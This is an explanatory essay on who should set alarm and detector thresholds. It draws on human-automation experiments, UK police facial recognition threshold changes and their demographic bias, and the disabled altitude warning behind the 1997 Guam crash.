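In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people choose how much information they saw about an automated adviser's reasoning. Participants picked the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission, with advice that was sometimes wrong. They asked for the more detailed information on 41% of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult. Having the choice did not make their use of the advice more accurate, but neither did giving everyone more detail, so participants had little to gain by choosing well. More relevant to threshold control, the level of risk in a decision had no effect on whether people asked for more detail. The students on the simulated production line similarly took little account of the cost of errors when they set their thresholds.

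An experiment on breast X-rays shows how a choice about whether to see advice can act like a change of threshold. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) trained students to look for cancers, which were present in 10% of the images. A simulated computer aid put red boxes around suspicious areas, correctly marking 60% of the cancers but also marking a quarter of the healthy images. In one condition, the boxes appeared with the image. In the other, students gave an answer first and could then ask to see any boxes before answering again.

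The students asked for the aid on 34% of images. When the aid was on request, they missed 32% of cancers instead of 26%, but raised false alarms on 17% of healthy images instead of 30%. Overall d′ was the same, so having the choice changed the mix of errors without making the students better at telling cancers from healthy images. Applied to all the images, these rates mean 6 more misses and 117 fewer false alarms per 1,000 images. Having the choice was therefore an improvement only if a miss is less than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The students made this trade unintentionally, by not asking for the aid, and they did not ask for it significantly more often when a cancer was present.

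In a second experiment, Kunar always showed the boxes after students had given a first answer. They missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the boxes appeared with the image, and made no more false alarms. Kunar recommends this arrangement as the default. It also did better than aid on request, but that comparison is weaker because it involves a different experiment, in which Kunar had encouraged the students to take their time. Two earlier studies found benefits from aid on request. Kunar suggests the results differ because cancers were common in one study, and participants in the other earned points for good results and so may have asked for the aid more often.

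### What having a choice does for trust and willingness

The best evidence that control helps comes from forecasting research, where it made people willing to use a good tool. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) examined why people avoid statistical models after learning that the models make mistakes, even when the models are more accurate than the people themselves. In the first study, 288 people predicted how 20 school students had ranked in a maths test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could use their own judgement or a model that was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged if they chose it. Others could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or overrule the model on 10 of the 20 students.

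People chose the model considerably more often when they could modify its forecasts, and their predictions were more accurate as a result. In earlier work, such adjustments often made forecasts worse, but people gained more accuracy by relying on the model than they lost by adjusting it. How much they could modify the forecasts made surprisingly little difference to their choice, which suggests that they wanted some control but not necessarily a lot. In a later study, people who could modify the forecasts were also more satisfied, rated the model more highly and were more likely to choose it again. Tight limits on adjustments led to better performance in the long run, and people with these limits were about as satisfied as people without them.

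An operator who can move a threshold slightly may likewise take the alarm more seriously. If so, the control could be worth having even if operators use it badly, provided that its range is small and the alarm is better than their own judgement. But the gain in forecasting came from forecasters who would otherwise have done without the model, so operators who already respond to their alarms have less to gain.

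Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a system works well. *Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better* (Roy et al., 2019) reports an online experiment with 750 people. According to *Intro to HCI 20 Automation*, a teaching text, the participants operated a simulated crane and chose between using automation again and continuing by hand. When they could easily correct the result by hand, they were as satisfied with very inaccurate automation as with accurate automation. Most participants strongly preferred manual control, even though it was much slower and even when the manual controls were very poor.

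*Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) describes a similar pattern in a small group of people with disabilities who used a robot. They preferred to control it by hand, although this took more effort. When they were in control, their satisfaction hardly depended on performance, but it fell sharply when the robot made mistakes on its own. An operator who has chosen a threshold may therefore forgive errors they would have complained about with a factory setting. This could lead them to keep using the alarm despite false alarms, but also to keep a bad threshold.

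Some kinds of control reduce trust. The literature review in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites studies in which people who could only correct a system's mistakes came to underrate its accuracy and trust it less. People whose feedback seems to have no effect can also end up more frustrated than if they had no control. A threshold control carries this risk because the effect of a small change is hard to notice. Raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.2 reduces the number of alarms from 193 to 149 per 1,000 cases. Over a shift with 50 cases, that is about seven alarms instead of ten, and chance alone often produces a difference that large.

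### Designing the control

The current setting should be visible to everyone who acts on the alarm, including the next shift and any response crew. A number such as "1.0" means little to most of them. An estimate of how many alarms to expect in a shift, and roughly how many will be real, is more useful where the organisation has the records to make one. That estimate is enough for the day operator in the handover example. Displaying the detector's whole ROC curve would provide more observability than the job requires.

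Operators should also see the likely effect of a change before they make it. Johnson and colleagues gave their operator a virtual copy of the robot's arm. The copy showed where the arm would go before it moved, and turned red if the position was out of reach. The operator used it for 99% of arm commands in the hose runs. An alarm could apply a proposed threshold to stored readings. For a higher threshold, the records of past alarms are enough, because every additional event that the new setting would miss set off an alarm at the old one. The preview should separate real alarms from false ones, because showing only the drop in total alarms would make every increase in the threshold look like an improvement. If staff recorded which alarms were real, the preview for a change from 1.0 to 2.0 could show that it would have removed 129 false alarms and 17 real ones over the last 1,000 cases.

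A lower threshold is harder to preview than a higher one, because usually nobody has investigated the cases where the detector didn't raise an alarm. The preview can show how many more alarms there would be, but it should make clear that nobody knows how many would be real.

The default needs as much care as the control, because designers can't assume that users will correct a poor one. People asked for help on only 34% of images in Kunar's experiment and for more detail on 41% of missions in the study by Tatasciore and colleagues. Sliders may get more use, since most participants moved the one in the email study described earlier. The default can also limit how long a temporary change lasts. If the threshold returns to an agreed value at each change of shift unless the incoming operator confirms the new one, the night operator's forgotten adjustment doesn't carry over to the day shift. A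 reset in the middle of a shift would be riskier, because the operator might not expect it.

Logging the time and reason for each threshold change helps colleagues understand the current setting. It also makes the alarm's records usable. Suppose the detector spends half its time at 1.0 and half at 2.0. Without a log, colleagues could calculate only that 28% of all alarms were right, which is not true of either setting. Anyone who used that figure to judge the detector or plan the crew's work would be wrong on every shift.

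Limiting the range of threshold settings makes the detector more predictable for the rest of the team. Klein and colleagues make the same point about policies, by which they mean explicit bounds that people place on a machine's behaviour and can change as needed. If the threshold in the running example must stay between 0.6 and 1.3, a colleague who doesn't know the setting still knows that between 15% and 29% of alarms are correct, and that at most about 1.4% of cases without an alarm contain an event. If an ideal operator wrongly believes that the setting is 1.0, the extra harm within this range is equivalent to at most about 8 needless responses per 1,000 cases, compared with 59 when the true setting is 2.0. Within narrow limits, an unannounced change does little harm, so the team can manage with less communication.

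Limits on the threshold sometimes block a change that the operator is right to make. In the earlier example, where a rescue team hears where a missing person was last seen, the best threshold falls to 0.28. Stopping at 0.6 still provides about four fifths of the possible reduction in harm. The operator needs a way to override the limit in the rare cases where the rest matters, perhaps with a colleague's agreement. Johnson and colleagues kept such a fallback, which let the operator control each joint of the robot's arm directly. It accounted for only 1% of arm commands, but without it the team would have failed three of its five hose runs.

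## What happened when the settings of real detectors were changed

Organisations often change alarm settings but seldom publish what followed. Two changes are unusually well documented. In 2024, British police chiefs raised the match threshold of a national facial recognition system, then lowered it again a month later. In the 1990s, US air traffic officials switched off most of a low-altitude warning system on Guam, and two and a half years later an airliner crashed there. Managers and technical staff made both changes. In several other cases, which are less well documented, someone silenced an alarm on the spot.

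### Police facial recognition in Britain

The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. When an officer has a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, software can compare it with all of them and return the closest faces that score above a similarity threshold. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and police must look for other evidence before acting on it.

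The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the rates of misses and false alarms for the software the police use. A miss here is a search that fails to return the suspect's photograph although the database contains one. A false alarm is a search that returns somebody when the suspect isn't in the database. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 images. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 of the searches and absent in about 3,900.

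| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate, everyone | False alarm rate, Black women | False alarm rate, White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

On these photographs, lowering the threshold gains very little. If half of all searches are for people in the database, lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75 adds about 21 false results for every extra correct one. Lowering it further, from 0.75 to 0.70, adds about 65 false results for every extra correct one.

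The laboratory found large differences between groups. At a setting of 0.80, the false alarm rate was 0.04% for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so nearly all the false alarms among Black volunteers involved women. The rate for Black women was almost 100 times the 0.1% rate for White women, but that ratio is uncertain. The test included only 82 White women, with about one false match in 800 searches, and one more would have halved the ratio. The difference is still clearly large, because there were roughly 58 false matches in 590 searches for Black women.

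Raising the threshold can reduce this bias by one measure and increase it by another. When the threshold goes from 0.70 to 0.80, the gap between the false alarm rates for Black and White volunteers shrinks from 39 percentage points to about 5, but the ratio between the rates grows from about 4 to well over 100. False alarms disappear for everyone only at 0.90, where the misses become unequal. At that setting, the software found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of White volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers.

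A false match harms somebody in the database who looks like the unknown person in the picture and usually belongs to the same group. The laboratory calculated who would be falsely matched if the people in the pictures had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. Black women make up about 1% of those arrests, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would be 9% of the top-ranked false matches. White men make up 69% of the arrests and would be 29% of the false matches.

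### A month at a stricter setting

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an article for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, Wilding and Boffey use documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces, to describe how police responded to an earlier round of these results. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the council ordered a threshold high enough to reduce it significantly. The change cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

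The stricter system was the same software with a different threshold, although Wilding and Boffey describe it as a more accurate version. The 42 searches in every 100 that now came back empty, or about 10,500 of the 25,000 run each month, were therefore a mixture of false matches avoided and correct matches lost. Whether the forces were right to complain depends almost entirely on how many there were of each, and the published figures are consistent with nearly any split.

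Suppose the pictures in real searches were as clear as those in the test, and the stricter setting was 0.90, where the test produced no false matches. All 14 remaining results per 100 searches would then be correct. That setting finds about 92% of the people who are in the database, so about 15 of every 100 searches would have been for people in it. The old setting would have found nearly all 15, so the other 41 of its 56 results would have been false. On these assumptions, the police gave up about one correct match per 100 searches and avoided 41 false ones.

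But real pictures are often blurred or badly lit, and the laboratory warns that image quality can shift the scores so much that the threshold needs retuning. Suppose instead that 50 of every 100 searches were for people in the database, and that the old setting found all 50 but also gave 6 false results. If poor pictures kept 36 of the correct matches below the new threshold, the police would have lost those 36 to avoid 6 false results.

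The database also holds about 100 times as many photographs as the test did, so it is more likely to contain an innocent person's lookalike. If every photograph had the same small, independent chance of a false match, the false alarm rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to roughly 20%. The first of the two stories can be true only if the old false alarm rate was about 48%. No threshold in the test produced an overall rate that high, but the size of the database makes it believable.

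The police could have used their own files to estimate how many of the matches lost at the stricter setting were correct. When a search returned a match only at the lower setting, an operator compared the candidate with the picture. The police could have sampled a few hundred of these searches and counted how many ended in a confirmed identification. The council's documents, as Wilding and Boffey quote them, record a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" and forces' complaints about "results of limited benefit", but neither phrase shows whether the lost matches were correct.

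### Why the pressure ran towards a lower threshold

Operators of most alarms notice false alarms and overlook misses, which gives them a reason to raise the threshold. Investigators who search a database are in the opposite position, because an empty result is obvious at once and feels like a miss, even when the suspect was never in the database. A false match looks like a lead until someone rules it out, which takes work and may happen too late or never. The forces therefore saw the drawbacks of the higher threshold within weeks, while the people who benefited didn't know they might have come up in a search.

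The police lead for the database defended the reversal as a way to protect "the public from those who could cause harm", in a statement quoted by the news site DESIblitz. This concern about misses may be justified, since a missed match in a murder inquiry can do far more harm than an hour spent ruling out a stranger. But the same threshold seems to have applied to all searches, and the argument is much weaker in a search for a shoplifter.

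The defence also relied on the people who check the matches. If operators and investigators reject nearly all false matches, a low threshold does little harm beyond taking up their time. In the earlier inspection example, cheap and perfect checks likewise made it worthwhile to flag more than half of all cases. The National Physical Laboratory left these checks out of its evaluation. According to the police documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database by November 2025. Wilding and Boffey add that nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match.

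Police inspectors later found weaknesses in the checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian story on the inspectorate's report. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries, and some acted without enough corroboration. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. Errors are more likely with such pictures than the laboratory's error rates suggest. These findings show that the checks are imperfect, but they don't include the rate at which the checks miss false matches.

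Outsiders had little chance to object to either change. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* on 5 December 2025. Despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before, more than a year after the threshold had gone up and come down again. The Home Office and the police chiefs also refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold, but the Home Office's summary gives a hit rate of over 99% at the police's setting. In the laboratory's test, thresholds from just under 0.80 down to 0.70 all gave hit rates that high, while the false alarm rate rose from about 3% to 33%.

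A better detector would ease the dispute more than any change to the old one's settings. After the Home Office updated the software in 2021, tests in 2022 showed seven times as many correct matches, though women still had more false ones. The Home Office has since bought another algorithm, which it says can be used at settings with no significant differences between groups, and in late 2025 it planned operational tests for early 2026. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police already had software of that kind from the Japanese company NEC. According to Computer Weekly, the National Physical Laboratory found no significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.6. That threshold can't be applied to the national database, because each algorithm has its own scale of scores. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police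 paused its live facial recognition, which scans passers-by, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks.

### The altitude warning on Guam

On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 approaching Guam's airport at night flew into a hill about three miles short of the runway. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board. Air traffic controllers on the island had a minimum safe altitude warning system, which should flash and sound when an aircraft descends, or is about to descend, below a safe height. It gave no alert because officials had deliberately disabled it across almost all of Guam's airspace.

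The National Transportation Safety Board's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), an exhibit from its investigation, records that Guam's minimum safe altitude warning had been producing many nuisance alarms. In March 1993, staff there prepared new software settings that confined the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. The ring covered less than 4% of the area within 55 nautical miles. Aircraft near the airport could not set off the alarm however low they flew, which for them was equivalent to an infinitely high threshold.

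Staff at the facility, the regional office and the technical centre of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, reportedly agreed to the change as a temporary measure until someone found a better solution. No document records the agreement. The new settings took effect in February 1995. In July, evaluators of the facility reported that the warning was inhibited and that a notice to pilots had gone out, but investigators couldn't find the notice. A new version of the software in April 1996 kept the same settings, which were still in place on the night of the crash, two and a half years after the change.

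Seventeen days after the crash, on 23 August, the FAA restored the warning to full operation with its parameters adjusted to reduce nuisance alarms. The warning still sounded falsely about 18 times a day. Nobody recorded how many false alarms there had been before 1995, so the improvement can't be measured. But there was evidently a usable setting between the original one and no warning at all, and the record shows no sign that anyone had looked for it with any urgency while the alarm was silent.

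### Whether the warning would have helped

In its *Safety Recommendation* (2000), the NTSB attributes the crash mainly to the crew. The captain briefed and flew the approach badly, and the other two officers failed to check him. The FAA's disabling of the warning was a contributing factor, along with its poor management of the system. (The FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, a later account of the accident, puts the disabling down to "reliability concerns".)

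An audible alarm might well have made a difference, because the controller was not watching the flight. He had stopped following it after handing it over to the airport tower, although the rules required him to continue. The aircraft crossed a beacon on its approach almost 800 feet too low, and he would have seen this on his radar if he had been looking. The recordings show him idle for the last 21 seconds before the crash.

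The controller's only working alert was on a second radar display, which had a cruder form of the warning. It appeared about six seconds before the impact and stayed until at least 23 seconds after it, but he didn't notice. Six seconds would probably have been too late anyway. But since he missed this alert, he might also have missed an earlier one, particularly from a system that had been giving false alarms all day. The NTSB concluded only that he might have prevented the accident, or made it less severe, by following procedures strictly.

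Even a small chance that controllers would respond to the warning would have justified the false alarms. Suppose that such a crash threatens the airport once in a century, that the warning sounds falsely 18 times a day, and that controllers' responses to it would save only one threatened flight in ten. The warning would then produce about 6.6 million false alarms for each flight it saved. If each false alarm took ten seconds of a controller's attention, saving one airliner full of people would take about 18,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's working time. This calculation leaves out the harm that false alarms do by distracting controllers from other aircraft, but that harm would have to be very large to reverse the result.

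After the crash, the FAA rechecked the warning at all 193 sites that had it. The one at Fayetteville, North Carolina, did not match a recently installed radar, and test flights at 23 sites revealed a disabled area at Florence, South Carolina, that the FAA hadn't known about. Inspectors commissioning a new radar had never been required to test the warning. The FAA made such tests compulsory and began to set up central oversight of software changes. It also sent help to Aspen and Palm Springs, two airports with many low-altitude alarms, where staff might otherwise have been tempted to do what was done at Guam.

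### Alarms silenced on the spot

Ten months before the Guam crash, a small aircraft hit trees near an airfield in Maryland, killing the pilot and two passengers. The same type of altitude warning had issued four alerts during the approach. Neither the trainee controller handling the flight nor the instructor remembered seeing or hearing any of them. An investigator who visited the radar room found heavy paper over the room's only loudspeaker for the warning, apparently held on with masking tape.

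Cazares collects three similar cases from newspaper reports. In 1987, someone on an American warship off Bahrain turned off an audible radar alarm because its beeping bothered him. The radar operator was looking away when the screen flashed a warning of an Iraqi jet, and the attack killed 37 sailors. The same year, an Amtrak train crash near Baltimore killed 15 people, and investigators found tape around a warning whistle in the locomotive cab. In 2006, controllers at Los Angeles airport switched off the sound of a runway warning after a false alarm. Two days later, a departing turboprop narrowly missed a regional jet.

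Muffling an alarm is cruder than raising its threshold. A higher threshold removes the weakest alarms first, while tape over a loudspeaker makes the operator less likely to hear any alarm, strong or weak. In the running example, raising the threshold from 1.0 to 2.0 cuts the alarms from 193 to 47 per 1,000 cases and keeps 25 of the 42 real ones. An operator who stays at 1.0 but notices only one alarm in four because of the tape also deals with about 47 alarms, but only about 10 are real. People who can't adjust a threshold may therefore do more damage than people who can. These accounts don't establish whether the crews and controllers could adjust one, so they illustrate the danger but don't prove that such a control would have prevented it.

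These cases are also a biased sample. Investigators look for tape on a loudspeaker after a crash, but muffled whistles on trains that arrive safely usually go unreported. The Amtrak investigators learned that crews sometimes muffled the whistle because the sound annoyed them, which suggests that the alarm was muffled on many uneventful journeys. The increase in risk from muffling is unknown. Cazares gives no evidence that the warning would have sounded in time in the Los Angeles near miss.

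In response to the Maryland crash, the Safety Board wanted controllers to be able to mute an individual alert briefly to show that they had received it, but not to turn the warning off permanently. A computer would record each muting. The FAA planned a replacement system in which an acknowledged alert would go silent but stay on the screen until the aircraft was safe.

### Whose costs the settings reflected

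In most of these cases, the change spared some people trouble and left others with the opposite error.

| Change | Who made it | Who was spared trouble | Who was exposed to the other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police threshold raised | Police chiefs | People who resemble a suspect | Investigators and victims of crime |
| Police threshold lowered again | Police chiefs, after forces complained | Investigators | People who resemble a suspect |
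| Guam warning disabled | Local, regional and technical staff | Controllers | Passengers and crews |
| Los Angeles alert silenced | Controllers | Controllers | Passengers and crews |
| Warship alarm silenced | Someone on board | The same person | Everyone on board |

Operators can set alarms badly even when a miss would endanger them too. Whoever silenced the warship's alarm was among the people it protected, and the same is true of the train if its own crew taped the whistle. Irritation from a sound every few minutes can evidently outweigh a remote danger to a person's own life, so giving operators a stake in the outcome may not be enough to make them choose well.

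Control by managers did not guarantee a better choice either. Unlike a controller in the middle of a shift, the officials responsible for Guam had time to deliberate and access to technical advice, but they still chose the most extreme setting available. Their decision also did more lasting damage than a controller could have done with tape, because it applied to every shift, remained in place after a software update, and could not be seen by looking at the equipment. The police chiefs used evidence from a proper test when they raised their threshold, but they reversed the change because of complaints about the number of results.

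Vendors also influence which setting operators choose. In Utica's schools, described earlier, the scanner company reportedly told officials to choose the highest setting, but accounts differ on whether they raised it before or after the stabbing. If they raised it before, the scanner missed the knife at its most responsive setting, and no adjustment could have helped. If they raised it afterward, the miss happened at a less responsive setting, and the 50% false alarm rate that followed resulted from trying to prevent another miss. A dated log of the settings would resolve the disagreement.

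In most of these cases, outside regulators became involved only afterwards. The FAA was an exception only because it was both the regulator and the operator of the warning on Guam, so no separate body had to approve the change. This may soon change for the police. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office announced in November that it would create an independent watchdog to oversee police use of such technologies.
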